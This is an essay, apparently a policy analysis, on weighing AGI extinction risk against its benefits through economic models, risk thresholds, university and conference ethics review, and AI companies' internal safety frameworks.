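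Regulators in aviation and nuclear power fix the acceptable level of risk beforehand. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects some of their figures. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant each year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between two such limits, many regulators require operators to keep the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means making improvements until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

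A fixed threshold still requires reviewers to estimate the risk, but they do not have to weigh the benefits again in each case, because regulators can consider them when they set the limit. An AGI with a 1% chance of causing extinction would fail the nuclear standard, since it would expose each person to 100 times the yearly limit. The "broadly acceptable" risk of one in a million will probably kill nobody when it applies only to the neighbours of a power station, but the same risk to everyone on Earth gives Häggström's figure of 8,000 expected deaths.

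Marginal risk is the risk a project adds to what already exists. The board in the blood-pressure trial used this rule, and Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues applied it to AI in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). If a criminal can already find certain instructions with a search engine, a chatbot that repeats them adds little danger. Reviewers therefore need to know how much danger exists without the new model and how much the model changes it.

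This rule is usually the most permissive of the four for AGI, especially if reviewers count rival models as part of the existing danger. It works well for a single product, but over a long series of releases, each company can truthfully report that its model is only slightly more dangerous than the last while the total risk keeps growing. A fixed limit has the same weakness if it applies to each model separately. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggests that everyone has a "Faust parameter", the highest chance of extinction they would accept for the sake of AI, and puts his own at 2%. Häggström points out that if every release carried that risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after a few dozen releases (35, to be exact). Any limit therefore has to cover AI development as a whole.

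### How much extinction risk is wealth worth?

Suppose AI would make everyone ten times richer, but might kill everyone first. To find the highest risk worth taking, reviewers need to know how much people value staying alive compared with having more to spend. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000. That is roughly six times average annual consumption, which is about $40,000.

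Let u(c) be the utility, or well-being, that a person gets from consuming an amount c. Today's consumption is 1, and being dead has a utility of zero. Society should accept an extinction risk d in exchange for ten times today's consumption only if (1−d)·u(10) exceeds u(1), so the highest acceptable risk is 1 − u(1)/u(10). Valuing a year of life at six years' consumption makes u(1) equal to 6. The acceptable risk then depends on the curvature of utility, which is how fast extra consumption loses its value. With a curvature of 1, known as log utility, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich. With a curvature of 2 it is worth a quarter as much, and with 3 an eighth.

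| Curvature | u(c) | u(10) | Highest acceptable extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 6 + ln c | 8.30 | 28% |
| 2 | 7 − 1/c | 6.90 | 13% |
| 3 | 6.5 − 1/(2c²) | 6.495 | 8% |

The answers differ so much because utility has a ceiling when the curvature is above 1. At a curvature of 2, utility can't rise above 7 however rich people become, and it is already 6 today. Even infinite wealth would justify a risk of only 1 in 7, or 14%, which is hardly more than the 13% for a tenfold gain. Log utility has no ceiling, so a hundredfold gain would justify a 43% risk, and a large enough gain would justify any risk short of certain death. Extra wealth goes to things people could do without, while extinction would take away everything, including the food and shelter they buy with their first dollars.

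Jones works out the same trade-off for an AI that people can run for as long as they like. In his first model, the AI raises consumption by 10% a year, about five times the usual American rate, and carries a 1% chance of extinction each year. Society should keep running it until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the risk, which is 10. The value of a year of life starts at 6 and rises as people get richer. With log utility it reaches 10 after 40 years, when people are 55 times richer and have taken a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a utility curvature of 2, which means that extra consumption loses value faster as people get richer, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk.

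If the yearly risk is 2%, the ratio falls to 5. That is already below 6, so society should never switch the AI on, whatever the curvature. With log utility, raising the risk from 1% to 2% therefore changes the recommendation from running the AI for 40 years to not running it at all. Jones says that both percentages are "completely made up".

His second model avoids the need for such a number by calculating the highest one-off risk worth taking. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or immediately becomes infinite. In some versions, AI also halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy to 200.

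| Curvature | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log) | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

At curvatures of 2 and 3, Jones would accept less risk for wealth alone than in the one-off example, because people in his model get richer even without AI, only more slowly. AI therefore brings forward much of the wealth they would have had anyway.

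Longer lives change the result far more than infinite wealth does. Extra years do not lose value the way extra dollars do, and Jones describes them as "in the same units" as the risk of extinction because both concern survival. A reviewer who thinks AGI will mainly make people richer should therefore refuse even quite small risks of extinction, while one who expects it to double lifespans might accept a risk of one in four. Because medical forecasts matter more than economic ones, a company that wants approval has a strong reason to exaggerate the medical forecasts.

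Jones leaves out the options of waiting until the AI is safer and paying to make it safer, both of which would matter in a real decision. He considers paying for safety in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025). American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US GDP per person. If the danger falls within the next 20 years, this could justify spending 5% of GDP every year, depending on how much safety the money buys. Spending at least 1% is justified in most of his scenarios, even if future generations are given no weight. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

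Reviewers could use these figures when they set conditions. A company could show that its benefits exceed its risks and still be spending far too little on reducing the risks.

### The argument that delay costs lives

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) surprised many readers with its conclusions, because the philosopher Nick Bostrom had done much to make extinction from AI a serious subject. The paper compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. The condition is ordinary mortality, which kills 170,000 people a day.

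In his simplest calculation, the average person has 40 years left. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, and life expectancy rises to about 1,400 years. Launching at once then gives people more expected years if (1−x)·1,400 is greater than 40, where x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone. This holds as long as x is below about 97%. Even if AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the cut-off would be about 33%.

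Almost nobody would accept a 97% chance of death on those terms, and Bostrom's later models are more cautious. When he discounts future years at 3% a year, the highest acceptable risk is about 44%. He also models the risk falling as safety research advances, and weighs that gain against the deaths that occur during the wait. If the risk starts at 20% and research cuts the remaining risk by a tenth each year, the best delay in his basic model is eight months. If it starts at 50%, the best delay is over nine years. Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and research makes slow but steady progress. A short wait is enough if research is very fast, and waiting achieves little if research barely reduces the risk.

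Bostrom expects safety research to move fastest just after AGI exists, because researchers can then study the real system and use it to help them. He advises developing AGI quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before deploying it fully ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). He also warns that a pause may push work to less careful countries or to the military, lead governments to build an oppressive system to enforce it, or become permanent. He adds that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

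Häggström's strongest objection, in *Full speed ahead!*, is that Bostrom counts only people who are alive now. Including future generations changes the assessment greatly, because they would lose everything to extinction but little to a ten-year delay. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic added that any earlier generation could have used the same reasoning to risk humanity's survival for a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that this is not his view all things considered, but that he thinks it is worth working out as one part of a more complex view. Another participant defended it as close to what people want. Most people care more about their living relatives than about distant descendants, and in a survey by Schubert and colleagues, people asked in the plainest terms did not rate human extinction as uniquely bad.

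People may well care less about future people than about those alive today, but they can still care to some degree, and there could be a great many future people. But a reviewer who gives future people full weight ends up with demands that no government could meet. Shulman and Thornley point out in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that this reasoning would require people today to reduce the risk even if that took extreme sacrifices. They recommend that democratic governments use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, and argue that it already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

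Giving the future more weight doesn't always lead to caution, either. When Jones discounts the future less and assumes that AI lengthens lives, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, because so many future people would enjoy the longer lives. But he compares taking that risk with never getting the longer lives at all. If a safer AI could deliver the same lifespans 20 years later, most of those future people would lose nothing by the delay.

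Bostrom considers waiting, but his basic model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It assumes a life expectancy of 40 years and a risk of death that never changes with age, which implies that 2.5% of people die each year. His figure of 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8% of the world's population a year, roughly a third of that rate, because most people are young enough that they are unlikely to die soon. Putting 0.8% into his formula lengthens the wait in the 20% case from eight months to about 11 years. That is somewhat too long, since the people now alive will die at a faster rate as they age, but it shows that the case for hurrying depends heavily on assuming a constant risk of death.

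Pausing development is worthwhile only if people learn something in the meantime. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives a way to calculate this tradeoff. During a pause, people remain exposed to some danger, which shrinks only as safety research advances. If research reduces the danger by about 5% a month, a 12-month pause adds as much exposure as nine months at the original level, but the lab is better protected for the rest of its work. If research achieves nothing, the pause only adds exposure. A reviewer who orders a delay should therefore also ask how the lab will use the time.

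Developers can also learn about a system's risk by testing it. In one of Bostrom's models, the developer sets no launch date and tests the system repeatedly, launching soon if it keeps passing and continuing the safety work if it keeps failing. This leads to better outcomes, even though the tests he assumes are crude and usually cannot distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

All of these calculations need a defensible probability of extinction, and at present nobody has one. Häggström thinks the current risk is well into double digits, but he says there are no reliable estimates for the release of a new model. The calculations can still be useful if reviewers treat the result as a cut-off and ask whether their own estimate of the risk is above or below it. At a curvature of 2, and assuming AI does not lengthen lives, Jones's limit is about 5%, so a reviewer who puts the risk at 10% and one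 who puts it at 50% can agree to refuse. The cut-off doesn't help a reviewer whose estimate ranges from 1% to 20%, because that range includes values on both sides of it.

Small mistakes in the calculations can also change the advice. Houlden (2024) added pauses to Jones's model in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code behind his results on pausing. After he corrected it, pausing was the best choice in some cases.

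### Objections to weighing at all

Some critics doubt that such calculations are the right way to decide, partly because benefits and harms differ in kind. To compare extinction with higher incomes, Jones has to put a price on life. Economists mostly estimate such prices from how people respond to small risks, such as how much extra pay they accept for slightly more dangerous jobs. A worker who wants $1,000 to take a 1-in-10,000 risk of death has not agreed to die for $10 million. Using such prices to value the death of everyone is a large extrapolation. Losing human control over the future might kill nobody, so it is even harder to price.

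In the models, a 10% chance that everyone dies also counts the same as the certain death of 10% of people, since each person's chance of dying is the same. By Bostrom's simplest calculation, killing 96% of humanity today would be acceptable if the survivors could then expect to live for 1,400 years. Jones acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse than an equal number of expected deaths, and that this could lower the acceptable risk.

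These are good reasons to distrust a single number, but weaker reasons to stop comparing benefits with risks. A reviewer who approves or refuses AGI without an explicit comparison has still made one, but hasn't shown how.

The gains and the risks may also fall on different people. Jones notes that poorer people have more to gain from growth and should accept bigger gambles. In the one-off example with a curvature of 2, someone who consumes half the American average could accept a 26% risk for a tenfold gain, while someone who consumes twice the average should accept only 6%. Bostrom similarly argues that people who are old, ill or poor should generally want AGI sooner, and that giving priority to the worst off shortens the best delay to AGI.

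Both arguments assume that poor people would receive their share of the benefits. If an average consumer's spending rose by only 10% because most of the gains went to the owners of AI companies, the highest extinction risk worth taking would be about 1.5%. Extinction would still affect everyone equally. Before accepting a risk on behalf of the poor, reviewers should therefore ask who will own the AI and how its benefits would reach anyone else.

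AI companies have also asked almost none of the people at risk for their consent. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who wants to jump a rising bridge to save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, but who at least asks his passengers first. He concedes that the medical rule on consent cannot simply be applied to AI. If every person had a veto, no large project could go ahead, and with anything less, some people would bear the risk without having agreed to it. He instead proposes democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In *Full speed ahead!* he asks for consent from a solid majority of the world's population and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

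Bostrom answers that a patient also needs to understand the odds before deciding on surgery, and that one can study the odds without saying who should decide. This answer is reasonable but incomplete, because a patient can refuse surgery, while nobody has said how the world's population would vote on AGI or what would follow if it voted no. Lack of consent is also a problem for those who want a delay, since people dying of diseases that AI might cure haven't agreed to wait.

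Finally, the companies that make the estimates stand to profit from approval. Reviewers need their input because they usually know the most about their own models, but even an honest company may want to take more risk than the public should. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the danger of deploying AGI with other threats to humanity. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could look rational for humanity, and found that selfish people who value their own survival should take even more risk. He concluded that spreading safety techniques might not always reduce the danger, because it could encourage such people to go ahead. Häggström would require developers to prove beforehand that the risk is small, which gives them a reason to look for evidence but does not make that evidence more impartial.

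### Risk thresholds for frontier AI

Fixed thresholds could answer part of this objection. Koessler and colleagues observe that companies have strong incentives to judge a risk acceptable after they have measured it, and that setting a limit in advance makes this harder. A fixed limit also helps reviewers treat different dangers consistently. If a company expressed the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons in expected deaths, for example, it could hold both to the same standard. When Koessler and colleagues wrote, companies did not seem to have such limits. Google had promised in 2018 to proceed only where it believed the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks", which they call a very vague threshold.

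They do not recommend that companies base decisions on risk thresholds alone, because risk estimates are still too unreliable. Engineers can estimate an aircraft's failure rate from tests of its parts and many years of flights, but they have no comparable record for AGI. A strict threshold would also give companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates.

Koessler and colleagues suggest using risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds. Suppose a regulator decided that an AI must not raise the yearly chance of a major biological attack by more than 0.01 percentage points. Analysts would use a threat model to estimate how capable an AI would have to be, with given safeguards, to exceed that limit. That level of capability would become the capability threshold. Because the limit is on marginal risk, someone would also have to fix the baseline for measuring the increase, or the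 baseline would move with every new model.

Whoever sets a risk threshold has to decide how much benefit can justify a given harm, how much weight to give the cost of safeguards, and what to do when all the estimates are uncertain. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimate claim to make these choices, though they encourage companies to start experimenting with thresholds.

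Governments and companies have adopted the idea of risk thresholds but mostly left out the probabilities. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" without adequate safeguards. The commitments allowed them to define these thresholds by what a model can do rather than how likely it is to cause harm, and the leading companies have mostly done so.

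OpenAI's revised Preparedness Framework of April 2025 defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It set capability thresholds for such harm but did not specify how likely the harm could be before the company had to stop. It also allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. This made marginal risk part of the framework, measured from a baseline that depended partly on OpenAI's least careful competitor.

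Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, must define levels of risk by capability and explain which levels they accept. They may also add estimates of risk. California's frontier AI law of September 2025 requires large developers to publish their thresholds for catastrophic risk, and counts an incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The law requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material" but doesn't specify how likely such an incident has to be. Two companies could therefore both believe they are complying even if one tolerates a 1-in-1,000 chance of such an incident and the other a 1-in-20 chance.

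## Ethical review of research projects and papers

Reviewers can enforce a limit on risk only if they can withhold something the researchers need. Research ethics committees can refuse academic researchers permission to start, funders can refuse them money, and conferences can reject their papers. AI researchers publish mainly at conferences, where other researchers review each paper. Reviewers lose most of their power once they have approved, funded or published the work.

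| Reviewer | What it can withhold | Harms it considers | When its power ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research ethics committee | Permission to begin | Harm to the people studied | When the study ends |
| Stanford's review board, through a funder | The grant | Harm to society | Mostly when the funder releases the money |
| Conference | A place at that conference | Harm from the research and its later uses | When it accepts or rejects the paper |

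Reviewers who see a project early can still change it, though they have only a plan to judge. By the time conference reviewers see the finished work, the authors have usually collected their data and run most of their experiments. In 2021 a leading security conference accepted a paper whose authors had deliberately submitted flawed code to the developers of the Linux operating system without their consent. The developers objected, but no decision about the paper could have undone the experiment. For *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026), Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues interviewed 20 security researchers about ethics at conferences, and nine mentioned this case when explaining why conferences had tightened their procedures.

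### How well ethics committees work

Ethics committees have reviewed research for the longest time and have the strongest powers, so they are a natural baseline for judging newer kinds of review. Their record is mixed. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) summarises a large literature in which critics call the committees bureaucratic, inefficient and unreliable, and find that their decisions vary widely. In surveys, people still mostly regard the committees as useful and necessary.

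It is harder to establish whether ethics committees prevent harm. Lura Abbott and Christine Grady reviewed 43 studies of American review boards in 2011 and found evidence of variation and inefficiency, but no study of how well the boards protected participants. A fair test would compare reviewed studies with similar ones that went ahead without review, but there are few of those because the rules usually require review.

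AI makes the work of ethics review boards harder. Hantke and colleagues cite Macnish and van der Ham, who argued that these boards lack the technical expertise to judge security research. *Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)* describes a reference tool that lists the likely risks for each type of AI and stage of development. The tool is meant partly to stop reviewers from treating a low-risk study as high-risk, or the reverse.

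Committees disagree even though they have to consider only the people in a study. Reviewers who must judge the effects of research on a whole society will probably disagree more.

### Stanford's review before funding

Funders have usually asked scientists about the good their work might do. The US National Science Foundation, for example, judges proposals partly on their "broader impacts", but its wording encourages applicants to describe benefits. Prunkl and colleagues describe a British experiment in which nanoscience applicants had to list risks as well. Very few mentioned the environment, none mentioned future effects on society, and most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety. In interviews, these applicants said they lacked guidance and felt "out of their depth". Those who went further had brought in specialists from other fields.

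Stanford's Ethics and Society Review (ESR), which began in 2020, asks researchers about potential harms and helps them answer. Its first partner was the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), which runs grant competitions. In a statement of at least a page, applicants describe the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, propose principles for reducing those risks, and explain how their design applies the principles. The ESR added the last two requirements because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

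HAI first judges proposals on scientific merit and sends the ESR only those it wants to fund. At least two members of a faculty panel read each proposal, including one who knows the field and one from a different discipline, such as philosophy, history or anthropology. They write comments and score their concern from 1 to 5, and the whole panel meets to discuss the proposals that worry its members most. Applicants see the comments but not the scores.

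The panel then clears some proposals and asks the other applicants to respond. The panel's chairs handle this exchange by email or in a meeting until they are satisfied, which takes one to two weeks according to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*. Finally, the ESR makes a recommendation and HAI releases the money. HAI makes the final decision, so the ESR can delay a grant or advise against it but cannot block it. The ESR's designers planned to follow up through the annual reports that researchers already send to their funder.

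Bernstein and colleagues describe a proposal for AI tutors. The panel asked whose data would train the tutors, whether schools would use them to replace teachers, and whether a system rewarded for keeping students enrolled would neglect those most likely to drop out. The panel accepted the researchers' promises to design for a classroom with a teacher present, test the tutors with diverse groups of students, and work with experts on educational equity throughout the project.

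The reviewers accepted a weaker commitment from a team that wanted to build a sensor to detect stress in office workers. An employer or a repressive government could use the sensor for surveillance. After a meeting and a written reply, the researchers committed to explaining the privacy features of their design in every paper they published. That might influence other engineers, but it would not stop an employer from building a version without those features.

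In its first year the ESR reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for smaller seed grants. All six large proposals and ten of the seed proposals (29%) went through at least one round of feedback and response. In 26 of the 35 seed proposals, panellists raised a risk that the applicants had missed. The ESR eventually supported all 41 proposals.

In a survey of researchers whose projects went through Stanford's Ethics and Society Review (ESR), 58% of respondents said that the review had influenced the design of their project. The respondents came from 23 of the 35 seed projects, and the small sample gives a wide 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77%. All of them were willing to go through the ESR again, although 37% of those whom the panel had cleared without further questions would do so only if Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) required it.

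Interviews with 16 researchers give a better idea of what "influenced" meant. Four could name something they had changed, and one of them was considering rebuilding the whole project around privacy. Six were at too early a stage to name a change but expected the review to shape their work. Five said the review had changed nothing. The last interviewee might have made changes, but the panel's concerns were about data collection, which was already complete even though the review took place before funding.

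These results come from one university and rely on researchers' self-reports. Bernstein and colleagues did not record the researchers' attitudes beforehand and had no comparison group. They also learned that a few people had applied to the programme because it included an ethics review. Nobody has measured whether the finished projects did less harm than they would have without the ESR.

The ESR rejected no proposals, and it is unclear why. The panel may have fixed every serious problem, or it may have been reluctant to say no to colleagues. At least one panellist wanted to veto several projects. In the survey, researchers generally agreed that the ESR should have the power to reject an especially problematic proposal, but some interviewees had reservations. A medical researcher doubted that the ESR should have much authority because, unlike an ethics committee, it would not get into trouble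 for approving too many harmful studies.

Stanford HAI (2024) told the National Science Foundation that by November 2024 the ESR had reviewed over 160 proposals, worth over $67 million, from more than 250 researchers. Bias came up in 80% of HAI's projects, deliberate misuse in 61% and worsening inequality in 60%. Loss of human control, a central worry about AGI, is not among the seven most common risks. This is unsurprising because the programme funds many medical and educational tools, but it means that the ESR's experience is mostly with other risks.

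One case involved a risk closer to those that AI companies test for. A team planned an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals are toxic, and realised while writing its statement for the ESR that someone could use the algorithm to design poisons. The team offered to publicise the tool's proper uses and monitor how people used it. The panel wanted the team to do more, so the researchers consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, and concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate. They went back to the ESR, which began developing its own framework for preventing the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

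The ESR has also taken requests from outside the grant process and begun to expand into other areas of engineering and technology, according to The Stanford Daily. Bernstein and colleagues hoped that other universities would copy it and reported interest from companies, but most of its recorded growth has been within Stanford. HAI has urged the National Science Foundation to ask every applicant about possible harms as well as benefits, which would bring the idea to far more researchers than Stanford can reach.

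### Impact statements and ethics flags

In 2020, NeurIPS required authors to include an impact statement in their papers. The statement had to cover both good and bad effects, though authors whose work was very theoretical could write that it was "not applicable".

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The average length was 169 words, and 10% of authors effectively opted out, including a quarter of those who wrote theory papers. Authors used words for "positive" 4.6 times per statement and words for "negative" 3.6 times, though a word count is a crude measure of candour. In a separate survey that the paper cites, the vast majority of authors had spent less than two hours on the statement, and just under half had spent less than one.

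Some authors took the task seriously. The longest impact statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT. It discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail, and some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on these questions. But the conference gave authors little reason to make that effort, since it set no quality standard and would not reject a paper solely because of its statement.

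In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist, after authors asked for more guidance and flexibility. In the current version, authors report whether their paper discusses its positive and negative effects on society and whether the research conforms to the conference's code of ethics. *HELICS*, a paper on generating artificial genomes, answers yes to both and lists misuse and incomplete privacy protection among the risks. The checklist takes less time than an essay, but outsiders have a harder time studying what authors think because the discussion can be anywhere in the paper.

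NeurIPS also recruited ethics reviewers. An ordinary reviewer with an ethical concern can flag a paper, which sends it to someone with relevant expertise. In 2020 the organisers sent 13 papers with strong technical reviews for ethics review. They rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact statement or removed problematic data, according to Prunkl and colleagues. NeurIPS (2023) reported that reviewers flagged 502 of 13,321 submissions (3.8%) that year, and that 396 people had volunteered to review them.

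The flag rate had fallen from 4.4% the year before. The organisers attributed this to researchers taking ethics more seriously, and they may be right, but some of the fall may reflect a change they had made to the form rather than better research. The new form required reviewers of ordinary papers to specify what kind of problem they saw, and in 2022, 80 of the 362 flags on such papers had specified none.

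The system depends on ordinary reviewers to notice problems, and *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) warns that they will miss some papers that need a closer look. Flagged papers seldom face severe consequences. NeurIPS (2022) counted 31 submissions with confirmed ethical issues, of which only four were severe enough for the ethics chairs to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance. Under the rules that NeurIPS (2026) published in May, ethics reviewers can recommend changes, but only the main reviewers and chairs decide whether to accept a paper. They may reject a paper for gross violations of the code, but this is rare, and in past cases they invited the authors to revise and resubmit.

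Other conferences work similarly. NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021) reports that this language-technology conference conditionally accepted seven papers after ethics review, mostly asking the authors to clarify matters such as how they had treated human subjects. Hantke and colleagues found that at the main security conferences with ethics committees, these committees can only advise the chairs and cannot reject papers. In 2015 the organisers of SIGCOMM, a networking conference, argued at length over a study of internet censorship that had used thousands of people's browsers without their knowledge. They published it with a statement on the front about the ethical controversy.

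Conferences can strictly enforce simple rules. USENIX Security, one of the main security conferences, made an ethics section compulsory for 2025 and rejected over 20% of submissions in its first cycle, mostly because the section was missing. Organisers can easily check whether a section exists, but it is much harder to judge whether the authors thought hard about ethics. Several of Hantke and colleagues' interviewees feared that stricter rules would encourage mere compliance, with authors getting a language model to write the section.

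### What authors change after a flag

The best evidence on whether flags change research comes from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which publishes all its submissions and reviews, including those of rejected papers. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) used these records to follow papers after ICLR rejected them.

Nishi and colleagues collected 47,893 ICLR submissions from 2021 to 2026 and found 2,498 with ethics flags. The yearly number of flagged submissions rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. The flagged papers included 1,857 that were withdrawn or rejected. Authors often change the title or the list of co-authors before resubmitting, so the researchers searched a publication database for similar titles, names and abstracts. They then read the 601 best matches and confirmed 446 as new versions of flagged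 papers. For each, they compared the reviewer's concern with the relevant part of the old and new versions.

| What changed in the new version | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing related to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording | 153 | 34% |
| Both methods and procedures | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedures, such as consent or access to data | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods, such as data or experiments | 5 | 1% |

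In 83% of cases, the authors did not address the concern or changed only how they wrote about it. In the other 17%, they made other changes, such as removing details that identified people, adding safety tests, obtaining consent or seeking approval from an ethics committee.

To find out why, Nishi and colleagues read the full review history of 25 papers. Authors often replied to ethical criticism at length and made partial concessions that did not appear in the next version. Timing probably explains this. Reviewers can still raise their scores during the discussion period, so authors have a reason to agree with them. After a rejection, those reviewers have no further say, and the next conference appoints new ones who may never hear of the concern. The new reviewers may not notice it themselves, since in most of the 25 cases only one of the three to five original reviewers had raised it. In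 at least one case, that reviewer had also given the paper a higher score than the others, so fixing the ethical problem would have done little to improve its chances of acceptance.

Three of the 25 authors invited agreed to interviews. One said that reviews are "mostly to filter out papers". Another, whose team cut the disputed material, thought some of the criticisms were fair but regarded peer review as "an editorial process". The third rewrote the introduction and abstract, left the methods and results essentially unchanged, and compared review to a coin flip. Three people cannot represent the field, but their accounts fit the pattern in the papers.

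Nishi and colleagues traced only about a quarter of the 1,857 papers. Authors may have abandoned some of the rest because of the flag, which would be the strongest effect a flag could have, but the study's method cannot detect this. The study also leaves out flagged papers that ICLR accepted, whose authors may have made real changes while reviewers could still influence the decision.

Among the 446 papers, some authors who changed their methods may have done so for unrelated reasons. Some who changed nothing may have had nothing to fix, because a reviewer can be mistaken or can ask for a precaution the authors have already taken. The 17% is therefore a poor estimate of the total effect of flags, but it is much better evidence that a flag seldom changes the research when authors persist with a rejected paper.

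Nishi and colleagues propose that authors who submit a paper to another conference should confidentially disclose any earlier ethics flag, its category, and whether they had changed the research or disputed the criticism. An independent ethics reviewer would then make a new assessment, while the main reviewers would learn nothing about the earlier review. Authors would gain much less by waiting for a new panel, and one reviewer's mistake would not become permanent. The proposal would still depend on authors being honest, and it would have no effect on those who post their paper online instead.

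They also want conferences to require a short ethics submission before the full paper, while authors can still change how they collect data and design experiments. This would give conferences some of the advantages of Stanford's review. But when they start a project, researchers often don't know which conference they will submit to, or whether the project will produce a paper at all.

### Research that needs neither a grant nor a conference

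Most work towards AGI takes place in companies, which can fund it themselves and choose which work to publish. Ashurst and colleagues found that 39% of papers at the NeurIPS conference in 2020 had at least one author from industry, but a rejection does not prevent a company from releasing a product. OpenAI began offering customers access to GPT-3 in June 2020, while NeurIPS was still reviewing the paper describing it.

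Some of the riskiest work may produce neither a paper nor a product. OpenAI didn't need a grant or a conference's approval to run the unreleased research model that caused most of the trouble in the Hugging Face attack. Unless a law requires an ethics committee, as China's does, usually only people inside the company can review such a project before it starts.

A company could borrow Stanford's method by tying ethical review to something its researchers compete for. Bernstein and colleagues suggest jobs and internships. For AGI, computing power would be a more obvious choice, since training a frontier model requires so much of it. But an AI company would be reviewing a project it already wanted, whereas at Stanford the panel, the funder and the applicants had separate interests in the outcome.

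## How AI companies review their own models

AI companies have an interest in approving their own models, and some first tried to correct for this by asking outsiders to judge their work.

### Outside ethics boards

DeepMind, then a small London laboratory, made an ethics board a condition of its sale to Google in 2014. Google never published the members' names. The New York Times's *Ego, Fear and Money* (2023) describes a single board meeting, held in 2015 at SpaceX, whose chief executive, Elon Musk, was a member of the ethics board. Few people understood the technology well enough to judge it, and some of those who did had their own plans for it. Musk co-founded OpenAI later in 2015 as a counterweight to Google.

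In March 2019 Google announced a council of eight outsiders to advise it on questions such as face recognition and fairness. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her statements about transgender people and immigrants. Another member withdrew. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it, before it had met.

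Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had more success for a while. It set up an AI ethics board in 2018 and the next year followed its advice to keep face recognition off the cameras. In 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against even a small police trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop such drones for schools. Nine board members resigned, and Axon paused the project.

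The Axon board influenced the company while the company wanted its advice. After that, the most its members could do was embarrass Axon once by resigning.

### Who decides now

The leading AI companies now leave these decisions to their own executives and directors. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends the safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's top executives can accept or reject the recommendation, and a Safety and Security Committee of directors oversees their decisions. The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it promised Delaware's attorney general that the committee could halt a release even if the company's own thresholds allowed it.

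Google DeepMind has two internal councils. One, led by co-founder Shane Legg, focuses on AGI, and the other checks projects against Google's AI principles. The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, calls for a safety case before the company releases a model that has reached a capability threshold. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

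At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the safety framework, make the decision. They report to the board of directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no shares in the company and help choose its directors.

| Reviewer | Who appoints it | What it sees | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Safety Advisory Group | The company | Test results and proposed safeguards | Recommends |
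| OpenAI: Safety and Security Committee | The nonprofit's board | The executives' decisions | Can halt it |
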